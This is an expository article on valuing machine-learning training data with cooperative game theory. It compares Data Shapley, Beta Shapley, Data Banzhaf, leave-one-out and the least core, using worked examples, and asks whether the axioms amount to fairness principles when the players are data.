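# Whether cooperative game theory axioms suit the valuation of training data

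## What does it mean to value training data with a cooperative game?

Data valuation gives each piece of a training set a number that measures how much it contributes to the resulting machine-learning model. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing joint gains that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley's own examples concerned people, such as a landowner and peasants dividing a harvest. In 2019 two groups of computer scientists replaced the people with training examples, and the resulting method, Data Shapley, now has a large literature. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) lists the main applications as detecting wrongly labelled examples, selecting data, debugging datasets and running data markets.

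Researchers recommend the Shapley value largely because a theorem shows that it is the only rule that meets four short conditions, or axioms. Economists usually read these as requirements for a fair division. A row in a dataset has no claim to fairness, though the person who supplied it might, so it is unclear how much of the argument for the Shapley value still applies when the rule is used on data instead of people.

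### From a game to a training run

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a rule that assigns a number to every coalition (every subset of the players). The number represents what the coalition's members can achieve without the other players. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains that the theory takes these numbers as given and uses them to find the payoff that each player should receive or can expect. The theory does not model how the players bargain.

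In the harvest example from Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, a coalition without the landowner grows nothing, and a coalition with the landowner grows as much as its peasants' labour allows. Shapley says that one number per coalition is enough only if the players measure utility on the same scale and can transfer it freely among themselves, as they can with money.

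Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, build the corresponding game for machine learning from three ingredients: a fixed training set, a learning algorithm and a performance score. A player is one training example, or a whole source of examples such as a hospital. To find out what a coalition S can achieve, one trains a model on the data in S and scores it. For a classifier, Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, write this as

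U(S) = acc(A(S)),

where A is the learning algorithm and acc is the model's accuracy on examples kept out of training. U is the utility function. Nobody has a formula for it in advance, and each of its values costs a training run.

In Ghorbani and Zou's running example, 1,000 patients contribute their medical histories and whether they have heart disease. A small neural network learns to predict the diagnosis, and its accuracy on other patients is the score. The value of a patient's record in this game depends on the rest of the set-up, so it changes with a different network, a different outcome to predict or different fellow patients. Ghorbani and Zou consider this reasonable and don't claim to measure a universal value of data.

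The empty coalition also has a score, U(∅), since a model with no data can still guess. Game theorists normally set U(∅) to zero. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that this is harmless because subtracting U(∅) from every score doesn't change the differences between scores. Utility then means improvement over having no data.

### The value as an average over orders of arrival

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in utility when i joins, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). A player has one of these for every coalition of the others, and they can differ a great deal, because an example that helps a model with ten training points may do nothing for a model with ten thousand. The Shapley value is a particular average of them:

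φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|), with the sum running over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size that players other than i can form. So the formula averages i's contributions within each coalition size, from the empty coalition to the coalition of everyone else, and then averages the n results, giving each size the same total weight.

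*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives a second reading that is easier to picture. The data arrive in a random order, and each contributor receives whatever their data add to what is already there. A contributor's average over all n! orders is their Shapley value. This agrees with the first reading because the weight on a coalition S is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i (Narahari, 2012, *The Shapley Value*).

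Suppose two clinics, A and B, hold patient records for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a model trained on no data is right 50% of the time. Training on A's records alone raises its accuracy to 70%, on B's alone to 60%, and on both to 76%. If U is the gain over the 50% baseline in percentage points, then U(A) = 20, U(B) = 10 and U(A, B) = 26.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
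| A, then B | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| B, then A | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 8 | 26 |

Both clinics are credited with less than they achieve alone, because their data overlap and they share the resulting reduction. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a three-player game with the same result. The players achieve 7, 11 and 14 alone but only 25 together, and averaging what each adds over the six orders gives them about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3.

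### The four axioms

Write φᵢ(U) for the value that a rule gives player i under the utility function U. The axioms are:

- Efficiency: φ₁(U) + … + φₙ(U) = U(N). The values add up to the utility of the full dataset. Without the convention that U(∅) = 0, the total to divide is U(N) − U(∅), which is how *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) puts it.
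- Symmetry: if U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(U) = φⱼ(U). Players with the same marginal contributions get the same value.
- Null player: if U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(U) = 0. A player who never changes the utility gets nothing.
- Linearity: φᵢ(aU + bV) = aφᵢ(U) + bφᵢ(V) for any two utility functions U and V and any numbers a and b. With a = b = 1 this is additivity, the form in which many authors state it.

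The word "efficiency" can mislead because, as Serrano remarks, it fits in the economic sense only if two separate coalitions never lose by merging. The clinics fail that test, since 20 and 10 add up to more than 26, and diminishing returns to data will often produce the same pattern. For data, the axiom is best read as requiring only that the shares sum to the total.

Linearity has a concrete meaning here because a model's score is usually a sum or average over test examples. Ghorbani and Zou argue that if a training example contributes one amount to the prediction for the first test patient and another to the prediction for the second, its value for both patients together should be the sum of those amounts.

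Shapley's 1953 theorem states that the average defined above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Serrano finds this surprising because the formula consists entirely of marginal contributions, though only the null player axiom suggests them.

The proof, which Narahari sets out in full, also shows how each axiom is used. (Narahari follows Shapley's original list of three, in which a single "carrier" axiom covers efficiency and the null player.) For any coalition D, the simplest game built on it gives a coalition a score of 1 if it contains all of D, and 0 otherwise. Players outside D never change the score, so the null player axiom gives them zero. Players inside D are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to 1, so each member of D gets 1/|D|. Every utility function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these simple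 games, so by linearity each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values in the simple games.

The clinics' game, for example, is 20 times the simple game on A, plus 10 times the simple game on B, minus 4 times the simple game on the pair. The −4 is the overlap, which is split equally between A and B. A therefore gets 20 − 2 = 18 and B gets 10 − 2 = 8, as in the table, and no other division satisfies the axioms.

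### How the value came to data, and a gap in the argument

Jia and colleagues came to the problem while building a system with a large US hospital, in which patients submit parts of their medical records to a "data market" and analysts pay to train models on them. Someone then has to split the analysts' payment among the patients. This is close to the situation Shapley had in mind, and Jia and colleagues adopt all the axioms. They call efficiency "group rationality" because a rational group expects to distribute the full yield of its cooperation.

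Ghorbani and Zou also open with compensation for personal data, but their list of conditions for an "equitable" valuation is shorter. It contains the null player, symmetry and additivity, and leaves efficiency out. They then state that any valuation meeting these three conditions must be

φᵢ = C · Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the C in front is an arbitrary constant. (Setting it to 1/n gives the Shapley value itself. Their appendix prints 1/n!, which is a slip.) The free constant makes sense at first sight, because without efficiency nothing fixes the total. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) repeats the claim that the three conditions are enough for uniqueness and treats efficiency as a welcome extra.

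Ghorbani and Zou reject the simpler leave-one-out method because, they write, it does not satisfy the conditions for equity. This method values a player by the utility lost when that player alone is removed from the full dataset, U(N) − U(N∖{i}), and needs only one extra training run per player. In the clinics' game, the leave-one-out value is 26 − 10 = 16 for A and 26 − 20 = 6 for B.

Leave-one-out does satisfy the three conditions, though. A player who never changes the utility has a value of zero, and interchangeable players have equal values. Because each value is a difference between two utilities, the value under a sum of utility functions is the sum of the values under each. The uniqueness claim therefore fails without efficiency, since at least two different rules meet the three conditions and neither is a multiple of the other (18 to 8 is not the same ratio as 16 to 6).

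*Beta Shapley* (2021) correctly states that dropping efficiency leaves a family of rules, the semivalues, which differ in how they weight marginal contributions by coalition size. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) counts leave-one-out as a member of this family, alongside Data Shapley and the later alternatives Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) notes that Data Shapley is the only semivalue that guarantees efficiency. The least core, another alternative, starts from what each coalition could achieve on its own.

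Leave-one-out fails efficiency because its values, 16 and 6, add up to 22, while there are 26 points to share out. Scaling all the values up to total 26 restores efficiency, but Jia and colleagues prove that this breaks additivity, except in special cases. Suppose the clinics' data also serve a second task on which they do not overlap, so that each adds 10 points alone and both together add 20. Clinic A's rescaled values are then about 18.9 for the first task and 10 for the second, or 28.9 in all. Adding the two tasks' scores first and valuing the sum gives A about 28.5, so a contributor's payment would depend on whether the tasks were valued separately or together.

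So the axiomatic case for Data Shapley over leave-one-out depends on efficiency, the one axiom that Ghorbani and Zou did not list. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) reports that data valuation researchers dispute this axiom the most. There may be good practical reasons to prefer Data Shapley, and Ghorbani and Zou offer experimental ones, but those reasons don't follow from the theorem.

### Why exact values are usually out of reach

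The formula requires the utility of every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ of them. With 14 players that means about 16,000 training runs, with 30 over a billion, and with 100 about 10³⁰. Real datasets often have thousands of examples or more. Jia and colleagues note that for some simple utility functions, the sum simplifies to a formula that gives the exact values directly. Otherwise, when each coalition needs its own training run, one has to estimate the values.

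The standard way to estimate the values is to draw some orders at random, record what each player adds on arrival, and average. Jia and colleagues give a bound on how many orders guarantee a given accuracy. For 1,000 examples and a score between 0 and 1, the bound is roughly 2.1 million orders for an overall error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Each order requires 1,000 utility evaluations. They also devised a scheme based on group testing, which uses every trained model to estimate the values of all players. In theory, the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the dataset. But Wang and Jia report that neither they nor several other teams saw a clear advantage over random orders in practice.

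Ghorbani and Zou's answer, truncated Monte Carlo sampling, cuts each order short:

1. Score the model trained on the full dataset, and set every player's estimate to zero.
2. Draw a random order of the players, and start from the score of a model with no data.
3. Before adding the next player, compare the current score with the full-data score. If the gap is larger than a set tolerance, add the player, retrain, and record the change in the score as that player's contribution.
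4. Once the gap falls below the tolerance, stop training for this order and give every remaining player a contribution of zero.
5. Update each player's running average, draw a new order, and repeat until the averages settle.

The tolerance comes from noise in the test set. The same model scores slightly differently on each random resample of the test examples, so there is little point in estimating contributions smaller than that variation. Truncation also relies on diminishing returns, since one more example usually changes a large training set's score very little.

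The shortcut nearly preserves efficiency. Within one order, the recorded changes add up to the last score minus the first, and the last score is within the tolerance of the full-data score. The individual values are less reliable, because a player who arrives late is recorded as contributing zero, however harmful or helpful it would have been in a large training set.

Ghorbani and Zou compared estimated values with exact ones for a logistic regression on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, which were small enough for exact computation. The correlation was between 0.984 and 0.995. This is reassuring, but it covers only tiny datasets. On larger ones, they could compare estimates only with other estimates. Stopping after the first quarter of each order gave rankings that correlated at about 0.8 with the rankings from complete orders.

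They also propose a faster method, Gradient Shapley, which replaces full retraining with a single gradient step per example. Its values correlated strongly with the truncated estimates for logistic regression on synthetic data (0.9 and above), but much less on two image datasets with flipped labels (0.62 and 0.57). Shapley values estimated through sampling or gradient shortcuts satisfy the axioms only to the extent that they match the exact values.

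### Paying, selecting, and making a model safer

People put these numbers to at least three uses, and a good number for one may be a poor number for another.

When the aim is to pay contributors, as in the hospital market, the value becomes a share of a sum of money. The shares must add up to the sum available, so efficiency has a clear purpose. The recipients are people or institutions who may object to their share. Even for this use, Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly their Data Shapley value, which they consider more useful for the insight it provides.

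Data selection means choosing the subset of data on which to train. In one of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, the training set was 1,155 images of skin lesions from a web search, and the goal was to classify expert photographs of the same seven kinds of lesion. They computed values using accuracy on the expert images as the score, deleted the images with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their values. Accuracy on held-out expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Nobody gets paid in such a case, and the sum of the values is irrelevant. *Beta Shapley* points out that multiplying all the values by a positive constant changes their sum but not their order, and the order is all one needs to find the worst examples. Selection does raise its own difficulty, however, because its success depends on how the chosen examples perform together, while a value measures one example's contribution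 averaged over all the subsets it could have joined.

Safety curation is the removal, addition or reweighting of training data to reduce harmful behaviour in a model. The game can accommodate this in principle, since the performance score can be anything measurable. Jia and colleagues did something similar with adversarial examples, which were images of handwritten digits altered slightly to fool a classifier. As they put more of these into the test set, adversarial examples in the training set gained value and ordinary ones lost it. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) applies Shapley valuation to the data used to align large language models. A developer curating data for safety mostly needs to predict how much removing a batch of data would reduce the harmful behaviour. Dividing responsibility for the behaviour fairly among all the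 examples is a different task, and none of the four axioms covers what happens after a removal.

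## Which axiom does each alternative give up?

Leave-one-out, Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf give up efficiency and keep the other three axioms. The least core keeps efficiency and gives up linearity.

A small game shows how each choice changes the data's assigned values. Three owners hold data for a translation system. A and A' each have a copy of the same half of a corpus, and B has the other half. The system works only with both halves, so a coalition's utility is 1 if it contains B and at least one of A and A', and 0 otherwise. Real utilities rarely jump straight from 0 to 1, but the game combines redundant data with complementary data and has only eight coalitions to check by hand.

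A adds something only when it arrives after B and before A'. This happens in one of the six orders of arrival (B, A, A'), so A's Shapley value is 1/6. A' also has a value of 1/6, from the order B, A', A. B completes the corpus in the other four orders, so its value is 2/3.

### Semivalues

Game theorists studied rules without efficiency decades before anyone applied them to data. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, which a journal published in 1981, wanted rules that "describe the prospects of playing different roles in a game". They regarded efficiency as natural for fair division, which was not their purpose. They define a semivalue by four conditions:

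- The rule is linear.
- It is symmetric, so relabelling the players only relabels the values.
- It is monotonic: if no player ever lowers the utility of a coalition, no value is negative.
- If every player adds a fixed amount of their own regardless of who else is present, each player's value is that amount.

For a fixed set of n players, they prove that every semivalue has the form

φᵢ = Σ p(|S|) · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)], with the sum running over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

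Here p(s) is the weight on each coalition of s members. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1 over all the coalitions that i could join. Any weights that meet these two conditions give a semivalue, so semivalues differ only in how much they weight coalitions of each size.

The condition about fixed amounts is stronger than the null player axiom, which covers only the case where the amount is zero. It sets the scale, since any positive multiple of a semivalue would also qualify without it. Machine-learning papers usually include the stronger condition under the name "null player" or "dummy player".

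*Beta Shapley*, by Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, leaves monotonicity out of the definition, so its version of the theorem allows negative weights. For two players, the definition would allow a weight of 2 on the empty coalition and −1 on the other player. In a game where neither player achieves anything alone and the pair achieves 1, these weights give each player a value of −1, although neither ever does any harm. None of the methods compared here uses negative weights, so this gap in the definition doesn't affect them.

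Datasets grow, and one would like a rule that works for any number of players and doesn't change anyone's value when an irrelevant player joins. Dubey and colleagues show that each such rule corresponds to exactly one probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The rule then works as follows:

1. Draw a number t from the distribution.
2. Let every player other than i join a coalition independently with probability t.
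3. Record what i adds to that coalition.
4. Average over all draws.

For the Shapley value, t is uniform, so every proportion of players is equally likely. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) also lists the distributions for the newer methods: Beta Shapley uses a beta distribution, and each weighted Banzhaf value uses a single fixed t, which is 1/2 for the ordinary Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out uses t = 1, since all other players are always present.

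In the corpus game, A contributes if B is in and A' is out, which has probability t(1 − t). B contributes if A or A' is in, which has probability 1 − (1 − t)². Averaging over a uniform t again gives 1/6 for A and 2/3 for B. With t = 1/2 the results are 1/4 and 3/4, and with t = 1 they are 0 and 1.

### How much small and large coalitions count

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) expresses these weights as distributions over coalition size, which are uniform for Data Shapley, binomial for Data Banzhaf and beta-binomial for Beta Shapley. The table compares them for a dataset of 100 examples, where each example can join a coalition of 0 to 99 others. B( , ) is the beta function.

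| Rule | Weight on one coalition of size s | Share on sizes 0–9 | Share on sizes 40–59 | Share on sizes 90–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1 / (n · C(n−1, s)) | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Beta(16,1) | B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β), with α = 16, β = 1 | 79% | under 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Beta(4,1) | same, with α = 4, β = 1 | 34% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| Beta(1,4) | same, with α = 1, β = 4 | under 0.1% | 11% | 34% |
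| Data Banzhaf | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | almost 0 | 96% | almost 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if s = n−1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Data Shapley gives each coalition size the same total weight, so with 100 training examples, the empty coalition counts as much as all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁸ coalitions of 49 examples combined. Data Banzhaf instead weights every coalition equally. Since most coalitions contain about half the examples, it mostly measures what an example adds to a random half of the data.

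The parameters of Beta Shapley are easy to misread because their order is the reverse of the usual one. Its Beta(α, β) gives t a density proportional to t^(β−1) · (1 − t)^(α−1), which is usually written Beta(β, α). A large α therefore favours small coalitions, and for Beta(16,1), t averages 1/17. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution and gives Data Shapley, while Beta(1, β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows.

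### Beta Shapley trades the total for less noise

In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou argue against efficiency, starting from the fact that the axiom forces equal weight on every coalition size. They doubt that the requirement is sensible, or even checkable, when the values are used only to rank examples, and they argue that equal weights make the ranking worse.

Marginal contributions to large coalitions are small because of diminishing returns. If the utility is a negative log-likelihood, for example, they shrink roughly as the inverse square of the number of examples already in the coalition. The average marginal contribution at a given coalition size also depends on which other examples are in the dataset, and the variance from this source tends to grow with coalition size. The signal at large sizes is therefore small relative to the noise, but Data Shapley gives all sizes equal weight.

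The proof covers only coalitions much smaller than the square root of the dataset's size, and it needs a technical condition that Kwon and Zou checked by simulation. For larger coalitions the evidence is experimental. Kwon and Zou took 200 training points, flipped 10% of the labels, and compared the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled points. The gap between the two groups was wide in small coalitions, but in coalitions of more than about 150 points the confidence bands overlapped in all four datasets shown.

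The gap matters in practice when one uses values to find wrong labels. Across 15 datasets, Kwon and Zou measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled points that get flagged. Beta(16,1) averaged 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. A rule that used only coalitions of one example scored slightly below Beta(16,1), at 0.442, because training on so few points often fails. So the gain comes from giving more weight to small coalitions without relying only on the smallest. No axiom determines how much more weight to give them, so that remains a choice.

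That choice of weights also determines the sum of the values. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues whose values have the same sum in every game must be identical. If Beta Shapley keeps its weights, its values can always add up to U(N) only if one rescales them, which gives up linearity.

In the corpus game, Beta(16,1) gives A and A' 8/153 each, or about 0.05, and B 1/9, or about 0.11. A recurrence for the weights in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives the same figures. The values add up to 0.22 because 8/9 of the weight falls on the empty coalition, to which no owner can add anything. The ratio between owners also changes, with B's value about twice A's under Beta(16,1) and four times A's under Data Shapley. With three complementary owners, emphasizing small coalitions mostly discards information. Kwon and Zou designed this weighting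 for ranking hundreds of examples, where even a small coalition can usually train some model.

### Banzhaf and the merging of two players

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s. It is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the others:

φᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)].

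In the corpus game the values are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to 5/4. Anyone who paid these amounts would hand out more than the system is worth.

*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) replaces efficiency with a condition on mergers called 2-efficiency. If players i and j merge into one, so that j is in a coalition exactly when i is, the merged player's value must equal the sum of their separate values.

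One can see why the Banzhaf value meets it by fixing a coalition S that contains neither i nor j. Player i joins S with j absent half the time and with j already present the other half, and the same holds for j with the roles swapped. Adding the two averages gives

½[U(S∪i) − U(S)] + ½[U(S∪i∪j) − U(S∪j)] + ½[U(S∪j) − U(S)] + ½[U(S∪i∪j) − U(S∪i)].

The terms with only one of the two players cancel, which leaves U(S∪i∪j) − U(S). This is what the merged player adds to S.

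If A and A' merge in the corpus game, two players remain and both are needed, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. A and A' had 1/4 each before the merger, so their total is unchanged. Under the Shapley value, the same merger raises their total from 1/3 to 1/2, which gives the owners of the duplicated half a reason to merge. Casajus draws this contrast between the two rules, noting that the Shapley value guarantees an unchanged total only when all the players merge into one.

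Casajus also proves that the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies both 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom. Symmetry and linearity follow from these two axioms.

The guarantee covers only the merging pair. When A and A' merge, B's Banzhaf value falls from 3/4 to 1/2, although B's data haven't changed. The guarantee also doesn't extend to groups of three. If all three owners in the corpus game merge, the resulting player has a value of 1, while their separate values sum to 5/4. Likewise, if a hospital's 500 patient records become one player, the hospital's Banzhaf value can differ from the sum over its records. A data market would still need a rule for reconciling the payments with the money available.

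*Data Banzhaf* brought the Banzhaf value to data valuation because its rankings tolerate noisy performance scores better than those of other semivalues, not because it satisfies 2-efficiency. The paper rejects efficiency partly because a model's accuracy is seldom a sum of money to share out. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) suggests that 2-efficiency might be desirable when players interact in non-linear ways.

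The equal weights also make the Banzhaf value easier to estimate. One can draw random coalitions, train one model on each, and subtract the average score of the coalitions without player i from the average score of those with player i. Every trained model then helps to estimate every player's value. *Data Banzhaf* proves that, for a given accuracy, this needs about 1/n as many training runs as sampling separately for each player. It also proves that no other semivalue is a simple difference of two such averages. Witter and colleagues note that one can still reuse samples for the other semivalues by reweighting the scores. They reduce the resulting variance by first fitting a simpler model to the utility function.

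### The least core

All the rules so far average marginal contributions. The least core is instead based on whether any group of players would do better by leaving. Yan and Procaccia (2021) proposed it for data valuation in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*. A payoff vector gives each player i a payoff xᵢ. It is in the core if the payoffs sum to U(N) and each coalition's total is at least what that coalition could achieve alone.

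Often no such vector exists. The two clinics, for example, would have to receive 20 and 10 out of a total of 26. Overlapping data will often empty the core in this way, so one looks for the smallest shortfall e that every coalition would have to tolerate:

minimise e, subject to

x₁ + … + xₙ = U(N), and

Σ xᵢ (over i in S) + e ≥ U(S) for every coalition S.

This is a linear program because the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, e and the payoffs. The payoff vectors that reach the minimum e* form the least core. For the clinics, e* is 2 and the payoffs are 18 and 8. Yan and Procaccia describe e* as a subsidy, since no coalition would gain by leaving if each received an extra e*. The subsidy is hypothetical, and the payoffs still add up to U(N).

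In the corpus game the subsidy is zero. A' and B can achieve 1 without A, so they must receive 1 between them, and A gets nothing. By the same argument A' gets nothing, so B gets the full 1. The Shapley value doesn't meet this requirement because it gives A' and B only 5/6 between them, less than the 1 they can achieve without A.

| Rule | A | A' | B | Sum | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
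| Data Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 | none |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 | efficiency |
| Data Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 | efficiency |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | efficiency |
| Least core | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | linearity |

Leave-one-out and the least core agree here for different reasons. Leave-one-out gives A nothing because removing one copy of the duplicated half loses no value. Its values add up to 1 only by coincidence in this game. Under the least core, the owners of the duplicated half undercut each other, because if B paid A anything, B could offer A' slightly less.

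The least core usually contains many payoff vectors. If A' drops out of the corpus game, neither A nor B has any value alone, and every split of the total value of 1 between them satisfies all the constraints with e = 0. Yan and Procaccia choose the vector with the smallest sum of squared payoffs (the smallest Euclidean norm), which they call the egalitarian least core. Here it gives 1/2 to each owner. This tie-break also ensures symmetry, which the least core alone does not, since it also contains unequal splits such as 1/4 and 3/4. Other tie-breaks exist, and *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) reports evidence that the choice can matter in practice. The selection rule is therefore part of the method, although stability does not determine it.

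With this tie-break, efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom all hold, but linearity fails. Suppose the clinics' data also serve a second task, on which neither clinic's records help alone but together they add 10 points. If the tasks are valued separately, the clinics receive 18 and 8 for the first and 5 and 5 for the second, for totals of 23 and 13. If one instead adds the two tasks' scores before computing the payoffs, the clinics achieve 20 and 10 alone and 36 together. The core is then no longer empty, and its most equal payoff vector is 20 and 16, which gives clinic A three points less than valuing the tasks separately.

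A weaker form of linearity still holds. If one payoff vector needs a subsidy of e₁ in one game and another needs e₂ in a second game, their sum needs at most e₁ + e₂ in the combined game. Yan and Procaccia call this approximate linearity and doubt that data valuation needs anything stronger.

The clinics' combined game is also a counterexample to the paper's remark that the Shapley value and the egalitarian core coincide in convex games, where players add more the larger the coalition they join. This game is convex, but its Shapley value is 23 and 13, while the egalitarian core gives 20 and 16. The Shapley value of a convex game lies in the core, but it need not be the most equal point there.

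### Computing the least core

The linear program has one constraint per coalition, so solving it exactly takes as many training runs as exact Shapley values do. Yan and Procaccia therefore sample coalitions at random and solve a smaller program with only the constraints for those coalitions. Dropping constraints cannot raise the minimum, so the estimated subsidy never exceeds the true one.

They prove two bounds on how many coalitions one has to draw. In both, Δ is the probability that the procedure fails, and δ is the probability that the payoffs violate the constraint of a coalition drawn from the same distribution:

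- On the order of (n + log(1/Δ)) / δ² coalitions are enough if the remaining constraints must hold with the true subsidy e*.
- On the order of τ²(log n + log(1/Δ)) / (ε²δ²) are enough if each constraint may also fall short by a further ε. Here τ is the largest utility of any coalition divided by the smallest utility of any non-empty one.

The second bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, which makes it attractive when every training example is a player, but it also depends on τ. Yan and Procaccia treat τ as a constant because a classifier for m classes is right at least 1/m of the time, so τ is at most m. That works for raw accuracy. If utility means improvement over having no data, as the convention U(∅) = 0 suggests, a small coalition's utility may be close to zero, which can make τ very large. In the corpus game, A alone has a utility of 0, so τ is infinite and the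 bound is uninformative.

Both guarantees also give little information about the coalitions they leave out. In a uniform draw of coalitions from 100 players, nearly all have between 40 and 60 members. A payoff vector could therefore satisfy 99% of coalitions while underpaying every individual owner and every small group, who may find it easiest to leave. The analyst can choose a different distribution, and drawing small groups more often would make sense in a data market.

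Errors in the utilities are a separate problem. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) proves that if every estimated utility is within some margin of the true value, the payoffs lie in the least core with its constraints relaxed by at most twice that margin. Accurate estimates for almost all coalitions are not enough, because when utilities are either 0 or 1, errors on an exponentially small fraction of coalitions can move the subsidy from 0 to 1/2.

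Even the sampled program becomes slow when it contains many coalitions. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoid solving it. In their simplest method, they fix a tolerated shortfall, start from equal payoffs and go through the coalitions in turn. When a coalition receives too little, they raise its members' payoffs equally to cover the gap, then adjust all payoffs so that they again add up to the total. A more elaborate version searches for the smallest workable shortfall at the same time, using random batches of coalitions. Unlike Yan and Procaccia, they rule out negative payoffs from the start.

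The nucleolus, introduced in 1969, avoids an arbitrary tie-break by continuing the minimisation. It makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on, until exactly one payoff vector remains. Yan and Procaccia prove that even a rough approximation is infeasible in general. With n ≥ 9 players and small error tolerances, any deterministic algorithm must sample on the order of 2^(n/3) coalitions in the worst case. For 90 players, that is about a billion, up to a constant factor.

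The nucleolus seems to be nearly as hard to compute in typical games as in the worst case. Yan and Procaccia treated the input features of three datasets as players, with 10 to 14 features in each, which kept the games small enough to solve exactly. A small sample of coalitions gave payoffs that satisfied almost all of the least-core constraints. For the nucleolus, most coalitions still missed their targets even when the sample included a sizeable fraction of all coalitions. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) offers much faster methods for convex games and finds the least-core value in at most 2n − 2 rounds, but training data seldom form a convex game because they have diminishing returns.

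## Are these axioms principles of fairness when the players are data?

When a company values individual examples in a dataset it already owns, the axioms are conditions for measuring value consistently, and violating one doesn't wrong anyone. The moral case for the axioms is therefore about how data owners are treated.

Game theorists also interpret the Shapley value in ways that have little to do with fairness. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proved that it equals a person's utility of playing a game exactly when that person is neutral towards both ordinary risk and "strategic risk", the uncertainty about how the players will interact. These interpretations could suit a data owner who wants to know what joining a pool is worth, but not a training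 example, because it has no prospects to evaluate.

In 1951 Shapley stated a further axiom that the value depends only on the utility function, but later presentations dropped it. Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, points out that this is a substantive assumption. Two situations with the same score for every coalition must get the same values, however the scores came about. So in a data market, who collected the records first, who copied from whom and who asked the patients for permission can affect payments only if they also change a model's score.

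Dubey uses the same assumption to give an unusually intuitive argument for the Shapley value. One can rewrite any game as a set of facilities, each with a fixed cost or benefit that arises once if at least one of its users is present. The obvious division splits each facility's amount equally among its users and assigns nothing to anyone else. Adding up these shares gives the Shapley value. Dubey put such problems to high school students, actors, politicians and others who knew no game theory, and they invariably proposed this division.

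The two clinics from the earlier example fit the picture well. Of their joint 26 points, only A's records can supply 16, only B's can supply 6, and either clinic can supply the remaining 4, so splitting those 4 equally again gives A 18 and B 8. The picture is less helpful for complementary data. If two owners achieve nothing alone and 1 together, the rewriting assigns each owner 1 individually and both a shared −1, and few people will have intuitions about a facility like that.

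### What is there to share out?

Efficiency is a reasonable fairness requirement when there is money to divide, but nobody can give clinic A its 18 percentage points of accuracy, because they belong to the model as a whole. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* lists efficiency with other desirable properties rather than with its "equitability axioms".

Shares of an accuracy gain carry over unchanged to revenue only if revenue is proportional to that gain. Suppose instead that a buyer pays a fixed fee for any model that is at least 75% accurate. The clinics reach 76% together but fall short separately, so the Shapley value splits the fee equally. Both this split and the 18-to-8 split satisfy the efficiency axiom, which requires only that the shares add up to the total, so someone still has to choose whether to divide accuracy or revenue.

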